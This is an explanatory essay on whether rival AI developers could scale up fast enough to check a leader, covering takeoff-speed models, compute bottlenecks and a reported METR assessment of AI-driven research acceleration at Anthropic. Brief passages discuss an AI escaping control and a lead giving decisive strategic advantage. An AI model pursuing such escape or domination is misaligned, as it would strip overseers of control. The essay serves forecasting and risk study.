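# Mobilization time versus takeoff time: could rivals scale up in time to check a leading AI developer?

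## The question and the terms it uses

Balance-of-power optimism is the view that rival AI developers and states will keep any one of them, or its AI, from dominating the rest. The name comes from international relations, where the balance of power is the tendency of states to arm or ally against any state that grows too strong. Optimists argue that many firms and several states are working on AI, that the others are close behind the leader, and that they could catch up or combine against it if it became threatening.

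*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes the position it argues against. Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, had heard people argue that sudden jumps in technology are very rare and that one project could hardly out-invent the rest of the world combined. On this view, AI will develop much as industry did in the Industrial Revolution, continuously and in many places at once, with methods spreading through trade and theft. Other projects will always be "only slightly less powerful" than the frontrunner, and coalitions will make up the difference.

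Elon Musk gave a popular version of the idea that rivals can check a leading AI developer in 2015, when he helped found OpenAI. He said the best defense against misuse was "to empower as many people as possible to have AI". In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom examined a variant about the AI systems themselves. In a world with many comparable systems, one that escaped control would meet others, presumably still under human control, that could "hem it in". Bostrom was unconvinced, because systems built from one template might all share the same flaw, and competition among humans did little to protect the other hominid species that once lived beside them. These doubts concern how rivals would behave once they had caught up. Whether they can catch up in time is a separate question, which depends on how long followers need to turn money,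 chips and know-how into working AI, and how long a leader needs to make its lead decisive.

### Compute and capacity

The leader is the developer or state with the most capable AI. A follower is any developer or state behind it that might act as a check on it. Both depend on compute, meaning the chips, data centers and electricity that train and run AI. Chips differ in computing power, so analysts add them up in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip.

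Developers have to divide their compute between serving compute, which runs models for customers and brings in revenue, and research compute, which goes into developing better models. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of a pause in AI development between two rival countries, treats these uses as competing for the same chips. In its baseline, a lab at full speed puts 50% of its compute into capabilities research and 5% into safety research, which leaves 45% for customers. Gan also assumes diminishing returns, so that four times the research compute only doubles the pace of progress. Under these assumptions, a lab that moved all its serving compute to capabilities research would advance a little under 40% faster. The figures are illustrative, but they suggest that both a leader and a follower could speed up by diverting serving compute, though only to a limited extent.

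Much of what a large state or firm could bring to a contest is latent capacity, meaning resources it could turn to advanced AI but hasn't yet, such as cash, power plants, engineers, chip factories and data centers doing other work. Mobilized capacity is the chips, models and deployments already in use for advanced AI. A country with a big economy can look like a strong counterweight because of its latent capacity alone, but it must convert those resources before it can use them to train a model. Mobilization time is how long that conversion takes, from the first usable sign that a response is needed until a follower has comparable AI running at scale.

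A rival can be "comparable" to the leader in some respects but not others. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), a RAND Corporation study of when early leads last, tracks the gap in technology quality separately from the gaps in deployment and hardware. A follower could copy a model within weeks of its release and still lack the chips to serve more than a small fraction of the leader's users.

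### Takeoff and decisive advantage

Takeoff time is the time from AI that can do most AI research to AI well beyond the best human experts. The reason to expect it to be short is that AI that does AI research yields better AI, which then does the research faster. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) distinguishes feedback cycles that run through algorithms and software from those that run through the quality of AI chips or the ability to make them in bulk. Software-only feedback is the most likely to outpace a rival who still has to scale up, because AI can improve algorithms and data on existing chips, while chip cycles have to wait for factories.

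Bostrom supplied the usual vocabulary in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He counted from human-level AI to radical superintelligence and called a takeoff fast if it lasted minutes to days, moderate if it lasted months to years, and slow if it lasted decades or centuries. The choice matters, as Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the book, points out, because it bears on which responses are feasible at all. Bostrom's reasoning starts from a simple ratio:

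rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Crossover is Bostrom's term for the point when most of the effort begins to come from the AI itself. Optimization power then grows with the system's ability, and progress speeds up unless recalcitrance rises to match. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff was likely. Grace rebuilt the argument premise by premise and did not think it held. She thought the most controversial part was the claim that a project at human level would either grow explosively or already be close to crossover.

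Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, defines takeoff by economic growth rather than capability, calling it slow if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles within one. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that the two measures can diverge when capabilities rise quickly inside a laboratory that has not yet deployed them. This is the difficult case for followers, and it is a good reason to time takeoff by capability.

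A leading developer might eventually gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it dominate all others. Bostrom defines this as "a level of technological and other advantages" sufficient for complete world domination, a definition Katja Grace discusses in *Superintelligence 7* (2014). The definition concerns ability, so a leader can have such an advantage and never use it. Whether an advantage is decisive also depends on what others can do. According to the EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might be useless for that purpose today. This helps followers a little, because they can prevent domination by staying close enough to the leader, without fully matching it.

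Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that even a real intelligence explosion might give no state or firm a decisive advantage, because the holder must also stay in control of its AI, and fast, incautious development makes that less likely. Losing control would not restore the balance, because rivals would then have to check the AI instead.

### The five steps of mobilization

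A follower has to notice that something has changed, decide to respond, obtain chips, train or copy a model, and deploy it.

Rivals may have trouble noticing a takeoff. The best evidence that AI is speeding up AI research lies in productivity figures and software records inside the leading labs, and according to Sarma and colleagues, the labs keep that evidence to themselves. They add that annual assessments would be too slow if transformative capabilities arrived in the late 2020s. Once rivals notice, they must decide whether to act. A firm may need approval only from its board and lenders, whereas a government may need a budget, new legal powers and the agreement of allies. Sytsma warns that the window for useful action may be shorter than an ordinary policy cycle, and finds that a follower gains much more from acting while the economic gap is small than after it has widened.

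A follower can get chips by building new factories and data centers, buying on the market, renting, or diverting chips from its own less urgent work. These routes differ so much in speed that any single figure for mobilization time will mislead. Once it has the chips, the follower can train a model through its own research or rely on diffusion, the spread of methods and models from leader to followers by publication, hiring, copying or leaks. Rendall and colleagues cite some sceptics of lasting leads who think espionage alone could make any advantage short-lived. Finally, someone has to deploy the model at scale in companies, ministries or armed forces.

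The steps can overlap. A government may order chips while its lawyers are still arguing, and a firm that kept spare data centers can skip most of the wait for hardware. Forming a coalition saves time on hardware, because partners can pool chips they already own, but adds time for them to reach an agreement. Kokotajlo expected such agreements to be harder to reach than trade embargoes, because he thought AI progress depends on a few gifted people talking face to face. He also remarked that a successful coalition would itself be another project that could gain a decisive advantage.

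### The timing condition

Catching up works as a check only if the five steps together take less time than the leader needs to make its lead decisive. The leader first has to get through the takeoff and then has to turn capability into power, whether military, economic or political. Against this, any part of the takeoff that went by before rivals had a usable sign is lost to them, because their response had not begun. In symbols:

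*M* < *T* + *P* − *U*

Here *M* is mobilization time, *T* is takeoff time, *P* is the time from capability to power, and *U* is the part of the takeoff that passes unnoticed. If the warning comes before the takeoff starts, *U* is negative and followers gain time.

In Gan's model, *U* can determine whether a follower mobilizes in time, even when both sides' resources stay the same. The baseline takeoff lasts 18 months, which is a scenario assumption, not a forecast. Because progress accelerates, the leader reaches the halfway point in capability only after about 15 months. Suppose that turning capability into power takes another 6 months and that a follower needs 12 months to mobilize. If the follower gets its sign on the first day, it has 24 months and succeeds with 12 months to spare. If it gets the sign when the leader is halfway up the capability scale, it has 18 + 6 − 15 = 9 months and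 falls 3 months short.

The atomic bomb illustrates these terms. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb program, and by Kokotajlo's account still needed four more years to make a bomb of its own. The United States did not achieve world domination in those years, and readers of Grace's post disagreed over whether it could have. One thought a few early bombs, quickly replenished, might have been enough. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942. Their disagreement is about *P*, because a monopoly on a weapon does not immediately give its owner power over everyone else. If *P* is long, even a slow follower can have time to catch up.

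Rivals can also try to lengthen *T* by slowing the leader. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that cyberattacks, or the threat of them, could keep a leader from rushing ahead, even if no follower sped up its own work. They do not consider the point conclusive, because AI may also help developers defend themselves.

### Why the durations divide people who agree on the gaps

Saying that a follower is six months behind describes a calendar lag, meaning how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. The capability gap is the difference in ability between the two at one moment. For the same six-month lag, this gap can be small if progress was slow over that period or huge if it was fast. Catch-up time is how long the follower would need to draw level if the leader stopped. In Gan's baseline, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a halted leader, because 81% of its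 progress at the start comes from diffusion, which falls toward zero as the gap closes. If the follower has the same lag but as much compute as the leader, Gan's estimate is 4.4 months, because the follower then has more chips than the leader had when it made the same progress.

The larger disagreement is over what happens in six months, and people can disagree about this even if they agree on who is ahead and by how much. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) uses the name "dominance doctrine" for the belief that once AI does most of the work of AI research, any gap can only widen. It quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote that in a rapid intelligence explosion "a lead of mere months could be decisive". *My takeaways from AI 2027* (Alexander, 2025) similarly argues that in a software-only takeoff of perhaps a year,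 open-source models would lag too far behind to act as a check. Sytsma describes the opposite expectation, common in the economics of technological change, that rivals invest, imitate and reallocate resources until the lead wears away.

People who expect a balance often cite Christiano. Commenting on Grace's guide, he agreed with Bostrom that there were several reasons to think a very rapid jump in capability would produce a decisive advantage, especially if few people had seen it coming. Without such a jump, he saw little reason to treat AI as a special case. His optimism therefore depended on *T* being long and *U* short. Kokotajlo adopted Christiano's picture of an Industrial Revolution running 10 to 100 times faster and still put the chance that one project could gain a decisive advantage at 30% or more. He later found a serious flaw in how that argument measured leads.

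## How fast AI research could accelerate without new chips

Economists and forecasters have modelled software-only feedback in enough detail to estimate roughly how long a takeoff it could produce would take. Much of their disagreement about the takeoff time *T* comes from different estimates of one ratio and of how long it stays above 1.

### The loop step by step

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, define software as everything that improves AI except hardware, including training algorithms, data, fine-tuning and the tools that let a model work as an agent. They estimated that AI software was doubling in efficiency about every six months, halving the computing power needed for the same performance. Software progress also produces new abilities, which they thought mattered more but found harder to measure.

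Once AI can do the researchers' work, each improvement in AI can speed up the search for the next. Training a model takes far more computing than running one copy of it, so a developer that has finished training can use the same chips to run a very large number of copies. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that a single leading developer could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, provided that expert-level systems cost about as much to run as today's. The leading companies employ thousands of researchers. When the copies find an algorithm that halves the computing each copy needs, the same chips can run twice as many copies to search for further improvements.

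It also has a harder job, because the easiest improvements have already been made. Eth and Davidson use a toy example to show how these two effects compete. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double efficiency, so the first doubling takes two months. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers now at work need three months for it. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months, and progress keeps slowing. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, two researchers finish it in a month and a half, and each later doubling is quicker still. The tipping point is where each doubling takes exactly twice as much work as the last.

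### The condition for acceleration

The same reasoning has a standard form in the economics of growth. Let *A* be the level of software and *R* the research effort that goes into improving it. Then

d*A*/d*t* = *a* × *R*^*l* × *A*^(1−*b*)

The left side is the speed at which software improves, and *a* is a constant. The exponent *l* is usually below 1, because people or AIs working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent *b* measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate, *a* × *R*^*l* × *A*^(−*b*). This rate falls as software improves unless research effort rises to compensate.

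While humans do the research, *R* grows only as fast as labs can hire. Once AI does all of it on a fixed stock of chips, *R* rises in proportion to *A*, and the growth rate becomes proportional to *A*^(*l*−*b*). Progress therefore speeds up if *l* is larger than *b*, or in other words if

*r* = *l*/*b* > 1

Each doubling of software takes 2^(*b*−*l*) times as long as the one before. With *l* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.3, *r* is 2 and each doubling takes about 19% less time than the last. If the first takes one month, the second takes 0.81 months and the third 0.66, and the infinite series adds up to about 5.3 months. The series can't continue indefinitely in practice, because the twentieth doubling would take about 14 hours, far less than developers now need to train a new model.

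The ratio *r* determines whether progress accelerates, but the size of *l* affects how sharply. Eth and Davidson ignore duplicated work, which means setting *l* at 1. If the first doubling takes a month and *r* is 3, the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. If *r* is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but software still improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year. They consider that roughly comparable to the present yearly gain from software and hardware together. So even if progress slowed, a leader could still advance somewhat, since it would start from AI that already matches human researchers.

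### Evidence on *r*

Researchers can estimate *r* before anyone automates AI research, because *r* is also the number of times software doubles when total research effort doubles. If total effort doubles every 18 months and software every 12, *r* is 1.5.

Eth and Davidson rely mostly on work by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Epoch's best-supported estimate is *r* = 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4), for image recognition between 2012 and 2022. Its other central estimates were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the amount of data that game-playing systems need and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Eth and Davidson argue that these figures leave out gains from fine-tuning and from new abilities, each of which might double *r*, and their best guess is about 1 to 4.

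This evidence has two weaknesses. Epoch measured effort by the number of researchers publishing in a field, but their average quality may have changed. Also, all of the progress happened while the supply of chips was growing quickly, whereas the software-only loop would run without new chips.

Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden try to correct for the second difficulty. Their paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), was published by Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI. They start from Epoch's 1.4 and double it to 2.8, because better training also yields more capable models, then raise it to 4 for improvements made after training. They cut it to 3 because experiments would no longer get more computing power each year, and to 1.7 because researchers could no longer make the easy gains that appear at each new scale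 of hardware. Finally, they cut it to 1.2 because returns worsen as software matures, and they give a range from 0.4 to 3.6. The result is close to the starting value, but several of the corrections are large enough to move *r* across the threshold on their own. It is therefore hard to conclude more from the 1.2 than that acceleration is somewhat more likely than not.

Chan and colleagues cite a later analysis that puts *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. They calculate that if *r* stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, AI would be advancing ten times faster than today within about a year and a half.

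### How much progress in how little time

Davidson and Houlden's simulation begins when a developer can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. They hold compute constant from then on and vary three main parameters.

One is the initial speed-up, which they estimate at 2 to 32 times the recent pace of software progress, with a median of 8. They used several rough methods, including a survey of five AI researchers. The researchers' answers implied a speed-up of 10 times when they gave a single overall figure and 28 times when they estimated its sources separately. Another is *r*, with the range just given. The last is the distance from the starting point to the limit of what software can get out of the same chips, which they estimate at 6 to 16 powers of ten.

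To estimate the ceiling, they compare AI with people. A human learns over a lifetime with about 10^24 computing operations, by one common estimate, and they assume that the first fully automated researcher takes about 10^28 to train. That leaves a gap of four powers of ten, give or take two. They add another 4 to 10 powers of ten for ways to improve on the brain, such as much longer training and better teaching material. They admit that this involves a fair amount of guesswork. In the simulation, *r* falls steadily as software approaches the ceiling, so a takeoff that accelerates at first eventually slows down.

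They estimate a chance of about 60% that the takeoff fits more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about 20% that it fits in more than ten years of progress. For the same amounts of progress in four months, the estimates are about 40% and 10%. A year of progress here means overall progress at recent rates, half from software and half from compute, so three years of overall progress from software alone requires six years of software progress.

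At the median, software progress starts out eight times faster than before, so six years' worth would take nine months. At that pace, a leader could make three years' worth of overall progress in under a year, even if *r* were exactly 1 and progress did not accelerate after that initial jump. To make ten years' worth in one year, software would have to average twenty times its recent pace. That would take either a very large initial jump or strong returns together with a distant ceiling. People who doubt that *r* exceeds 1 therefore have good grounds to reject the most extreme takeoffs, but they still have to explain why the initial speed-up would be small.

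Forethought compares three years of progress to the gap between GPT-2, which could barely stay on topic, and ChatGPT. An advance of the same size from AI that matches top experts would probably produce AI that is clearly superhuman in many fields, so the 60% is close to a probability that this stretch of *T* lasts less than a year. However, Davidson and Houlden assume that nobody pauses to check safety or legal risk. They also measure from full automation, whereas *T* starts earlier, when AI can do most AI research. A variant in which AI's contribution grows gradually over five years left the 60% almost unchanged and raised the 20% to about 30%, partly because they gave it more favourable parameters.

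### Slower loops through chips

If software alone cannot sustain acceleration, AI might still speed up its own progress by improving chips. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, distinguish a loop in which AI designs better chips from one in which AI and robots build more of them. They expect AI to automate software research first and chip production last, since it involves physical work from mining onward.

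| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates | Room for growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new model | About 50% | About 13 powers of ten |
| Chip technology | Many months to make the new chips in quantity | About 65% alone, 75% with software | About 6 more |
| Chip production | Years to build factories | About 80% alone, 90% with both others | About 5 more on Earth |

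They think slower loops are more likely to accelerate. Historically, each doubling of research on computing hardware has led to about five doublings in the computing a dollar buys, a much better return than software offers. Robots that can build robots have a simpler advantage, because doubling their number doubles how many new ones they can build.

For rivals, the delays matter more than the returns. A new chip design can enter production within weeks, but Davidson and colleagues estimate, based on the recent growth of Nvidia's sales, that making as many of the new chips as the world already has would take about a year. Rivals can use that year to buy, build or negotiate.

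Chip loops also involve more people. A leader can run the software loop inside its own data centers without anyone else's consent, but better chips depend on companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. Those companies and their governments would know that something was happening, and they could sell to a follower or refuse to sell to the leader. Davidson and colleagues expect power to be more widely spread in such a takeoff, and more widely still if it runs through factories, because China and the Gulf states have industrial strength or permissive rules. The case for balance-of-power optimism is therefore much stronger if takeoff has to go through chips. But the software loop doesn't have to wait for the slower ones, so if software accelerates by itself, most of the takeoff may be over before a new factory opens.

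### The dispute over compute for experiments

The most serious technical objection is that AI researchers need chips to test their ideas by training models, as well as to think. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. If a million AI researchers have to queue for the same machines, most of them may add very little.

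Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Davidson and Houlden set it at 1 and give labor and compute equal weight, so a hundred times as much AI labor on the same chips gives ten times the research input, before any loss to duplicated work. If the elasticity is zero, the two inputs work only in fixed proportions, like drivers and trucks. Once the chips for experiments are fully in use, extra labor adds nothing, so *R* stops rising with *A* and the feedback loop stops.

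Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute and got opposite answers from two versions of their model. In the baseline, the two were strong substitutes and the takeoff could go ahead. When they accounted for the growing size of experiments at the frontier, the elasticity was near zero. They had little data, particularly on wages and research compute, so the result mainly shows that the answer depends on how large experiments must be. An idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one, and if researchers can find out only by training a model close in size to the largest, experiments will limit how fast research can advance.

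Eth and Davidson offer several replies. More efficient software also reduces the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments each year. Researchers can also extrapolate from smaller models, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. Abundant AI labor could catch bugs before a run starts and stop a run as soon as its result is clear. Methods such as fine-tuning also need less compute. Eth and Davidson concede that the first reply is weaker if experiments must grow along with frontier models to stay useful.

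Davidson and Houlden also argue from history that a freeze on chips might slow software progress less than one would expect. Rising compute has not let labs run more near-frontier experiments, because each experiment has grown too, yet software has still progressed. This is a fair point about losing growth in compute, but it is weaker evidence that a vast increase in labor would help, which the takeoff depends on.

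Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that much past algorithmic progress helped mainly at large scale. In the extreme case they describe, a better algorithm improves AI only as far as the available training compute allows, and capability then stalls until more chips arrive. AI could then discover excellent algorithms that its developer could not yet use.

Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment that would settle whether labor can replace compute in AI research, in which research teams receive randomized amounts of each, but so far nobody has run it. The answer would change the contest between leader and follower as much as it would change *T*. If labor can replace compute, the leader already has what it needs. Otherwise the leader, like the follower, must wait for new chips, and it loses much of the advantage that made a short takeoff plausible.

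### Harder ideas, leftover tasks and slow training

The feedback equation already accounts for ideas getting harder to find, through *b*, and measured values of *r* include its effect on past progress. It is therefore not a separate reason to rule out a takeoff, though it is often presented as one. However, the estimates cannot rule out a future rise in *b*. Forethought gives a reason to expect one. If earlier AI has already sped up research considerably, it will have used up many of the easy gains before full automation arrives.

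Another weakness of the usual equation is that it treats research as a single quantity. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that this implies enough first-year students could replace one outstanding researcher. He splits AI progress into capability, the share of research tasks AI can do at all, and efficiency, the amount of work it gets from each chip on those tasks. Sustained acceleration requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to humans limit overall progress, while improving capability alone spreads a fixed number of chips over more and more tasks.

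Tadepalli's central estimates meet both conditions. The return on capability, comparable to *r*, is 3.45, well above the threshold. The return on efficiency is 1.07, which is barely enough, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. A software-driven takeoff occurs in 49% of his simulations. It never occurs in the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress, but occurs in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. He leaves out limits on experimental compute, so the probability would be below 49% if those limits are significant.

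Training time is a better reason to doubt the very fastest takeoffs. A large training run can take three months or more, and an improvement cannot help with research until it is part of a working model. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, shows how this delay limits the speed of the self-improvement loop. He measures the loop's strength with a number, *s*, that works like the reproduction number of an epidemic. If *s* is above 1, gains compound from one development cycle to the next. However much research a developer does, an initial gain cannot grow faster than ln(*s*) divided by the cycle length. With *s* at 1.5 and a three-month cycle, the gain takes at least five months to double. With a one-month cycle, it takes at least 1.7 months.

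Developers can shorten the cycle by updating an existing model instead of training a new one, or by using some of their efficiency gains to train faster. Davidson and Houlden simulated the second approach, halving the length of training runs each time the pace of progress doubled, and their results hardly changed. The remaining delay still makes it very difficult for software research, as labs now do it, to produce Bostrom's takeoff of minutes or days.

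Burtsev also finds that the loop can sustain itself across a whole field even when it is too weak to do so inside any one lab. Suppose *s* is 0.7 in each of two labs, so that neither could sustain the loop alone. If each also gets a boost of 0.4 from the other's discoveries, the total is 1.1, which is enough to sustain it. A leader in that position would slow itself down by cutting off its followers. This is one of the few ways a software takeoff could support a balance of power, but it depends on labs continuing to learn from one another as the stakes rise.

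### Tests that take their own time

Some sceptics argue that greater intelligence cannot speed up physical processes. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) simulates an agent that makes discoveries by choosing hypotheses and testing them. A more intelligent agent is more likely to choose the best hypothesis available, but each test takes the same time however intelligent the agent is. These assumptions limit how much intelligence can help. For example, an agent that always chooses the best hypothesis can be at most ten times as fast as one that does so a tenth of the time and otherwise guesses. When Luuk made each test take 100 times longer, to represent physical experiments, even the agent that always chose best needed 902 units of time to finish, compared with 9.4 in the digital version.

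The result follows fairly directly from the assumption that a test takes a fixed time, though a rich developer could run many tests at once. It still shows where a takeoff would slow down. Luuk accepts that the bottleneck largely doesn't apply to purely digital fields, and AI research is mostly digital. Chan and colleagues similarly say that AI agents can quickly test changes to AI software, while progress in biology may depend on slower and costlier feedback.

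The objection therefore does little to undermine the software loop, but it does more to undermine the assumption that AI which is superhuman at AI research will soon be superhuman at everything. Cunningham and colleagues think AI is more likely in the near term to speed up only tasks whose results a computer can check than to speed up work broadly. In that case, a follower might face a leader that has made large advances in algorithms and mathematics but only modest ones in materials or medicine.

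### Whether the loop is strong enough yet

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, a sceptical essay, the technology writer and novelist Naam (2026) argues that the loop in which AI speeds up AI research would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger than it is now to sustain itself, let alone run away. He sees no sign of runaway acceleration in the data, and argues that maintaining even the current pace takes exponentially more resources. He still expects very rapid progress, and acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

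Cunningham and colleagues also conclude that the loop is too weak at present, but by a much smaller margin. They multiply three quantities, and the loop is strong enough if the product exceeds 1. The first is the return to research effort, which corresponds to *r*. It is about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The second is how much capability rises with efficiency. Each time efficiency grows by a factor of 2.7, capability rises by about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The third is how much research effort increases with each point of capability. For the product to exceed 1, this increase must be more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

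They estimate the actual figure at 9% per index point by spreading the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. They think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, but also expect the return per point to be rising. Chan and colleagues, citing this work, judge that newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

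The gap between 9% and 15% is less certain than it looks. If researchers had become only 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive over those 16 points, the shortfall would be five- to tenfold, which is Naam's figure. But Cunningham and colleagues list a recent estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. Using that rate in their formula, with everything else unchanged, lowers the threshold to about 7%, which the loop would already exceed. Faster growth in research inputs would raise the threshold again, and OpenAI has reported that the share of its research compute going to AI coding rose a hundredfold in six months.

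Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, who helped build the model, call its calibration "very loose" in a 2026 note for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. They find none of the proposed bottlenecks overwhelming and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. Tadepalli reached a similar position from different data. He attributes 45% of the uncertainty about whether a takeoff occurs to the rate of efficiency progress, more than to all his other inputs combined. The figures that Cunningham and colleagues most want from AI companies include efficiency progress and how labs divide their research budgets among staff, experiments and AI labor. They found almost no public data on how much compute labs use to run AI researchers.

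## Measured acceleration so far, and how much of it rivals can see

Labs hold much of the data that these models lack, and in 2026 Anthropic let an outside evaluator see some of its data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how much faster the company is improving its AI models. Anthropic redacted most of the supporting evidence, so the assessment is also a good test of how much rivals can learn about a leader.

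### What METR found inside Anthropic

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August 12 to October 29, 2026, working the combined hours of roughly two and a half full-time employees. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI usage. METR took no payment. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR judged the unreleased models from records and interviews and did not try them itself.

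The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR dated each unreleased model by the day most Anthropic employees could use it. After October 2025, scores rose about 1.9 times as fast as they had between March 2024 and then, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The true uncertainty is wider than that interval. Brinsa explains that it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of models. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the test tasks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Anthropic's progress had also been relatively slow for a period before late 2025, which may make the later pace look more impressive than it was. Most of the team still concluded, partly from evidence they could not publish, that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as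 before on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration under way in October 2026. It was confident that training compute had not grown faster than before, but thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest cause. Another said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now tried far more.

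AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers described "signs of life". Takeoff, which starts when AI can do most AI research, had therefore probably not begun. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

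### Whether followers are accelerating too

When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR offers two explanations, both about how to score Anthropic's models. Either the 1.9 rests on scores that are too low for Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other developers do. The 1.4 may therefore not be the pace of the whole industry, and may not show that followers were sharing in the speed-up.

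The 1.4 is therefore better read as a second, lower estimate of Anthropic's own acceleration, and it does not show whether followers are speeding up. If the explanation is that the early scores are too low, Anthropic's lead is growing more slowly than the headline figure suggests. If it is that other developers tune their models more to the tests, they are further behind than their scores suggest.

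Trends for individual labs are more informative. The blogger nostalgebraist (2024) added a comparison to *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of notes, after METR's report came out. On the ordinary Epoch index, OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Developers train these models by reinforcement learning, or trial and error with rewards, to work through a problem before answering. Anthropic's rate did not change then, but it roughly doubled in late 2025. The blogger asks why this later change is not just the same technique reaching Anthropic a year or so after OpenAI.

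If that is right, balance-of-power optimists have a good example, because a follower adopted the leader's method and then overtook the leader. But if METR is right that AI now causes most of the acceleration, followers will speed up only once their own internal models can do the same work. METR saw evidence relevant to this dispute, but Anthropic redacted much of it.

### From doubled progress to tenfold labor

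*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a three-step calculation to argue that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger speed-up of the researchers themselves. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

The estimate separates the contributions of software and chips. Capability depends on training compute multiplied by what Anthropic has called compute multipliers, which are better algorithms that have the same effect as adding chips. Training compute kept growing at its old pace, so the multipliers must account for all the extra progress. If software and compute each contributed half of progress before, software must now advance three times as fast to double the overall rate. If software contributed two thirds, it must advance 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for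 doubt about the size of the speed-up and AI's share in it.

The next step accounts for experiments, which need chips as well as people. Cotra gives labor and experimental compute equal weight, as Davidson and Houlden did. With equal weights and no additional chips, research output grows with the square root of labor, so making software progress 2 to 3 times faster requires 4 to 9 times as much labor.

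Finally, ideas get harder to find, as in the feedback equation. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, while the human workforce grows no faster than before, so AI has to speed up labor more and more just to hold the new pace. Cotra thinks the labor speed-up needed after several months may be about tenfold, though it could be substantially more or less.

Cotra compares a tenfold speed-up to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside, which is different from giving each researcher a team of ten. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, written in April 2026, calls this measure serial labor acceleration and considers it very unlikely that Anthropic had reached even a fourfold speed-up. By October, Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about 12-fold on average in informal Slack polls, which they answered by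 emoji reaction. METR treated the answers as very loose evidence.

Brinsa objects that feeling twelve times more productive does not mean building better models twelve times faster, because a quickly written experiment may still have to wait for a training run. Cotra's calculation already allows for this, since the shortage of chips is one reason a tenfold gain in labor only doubles overall progress.

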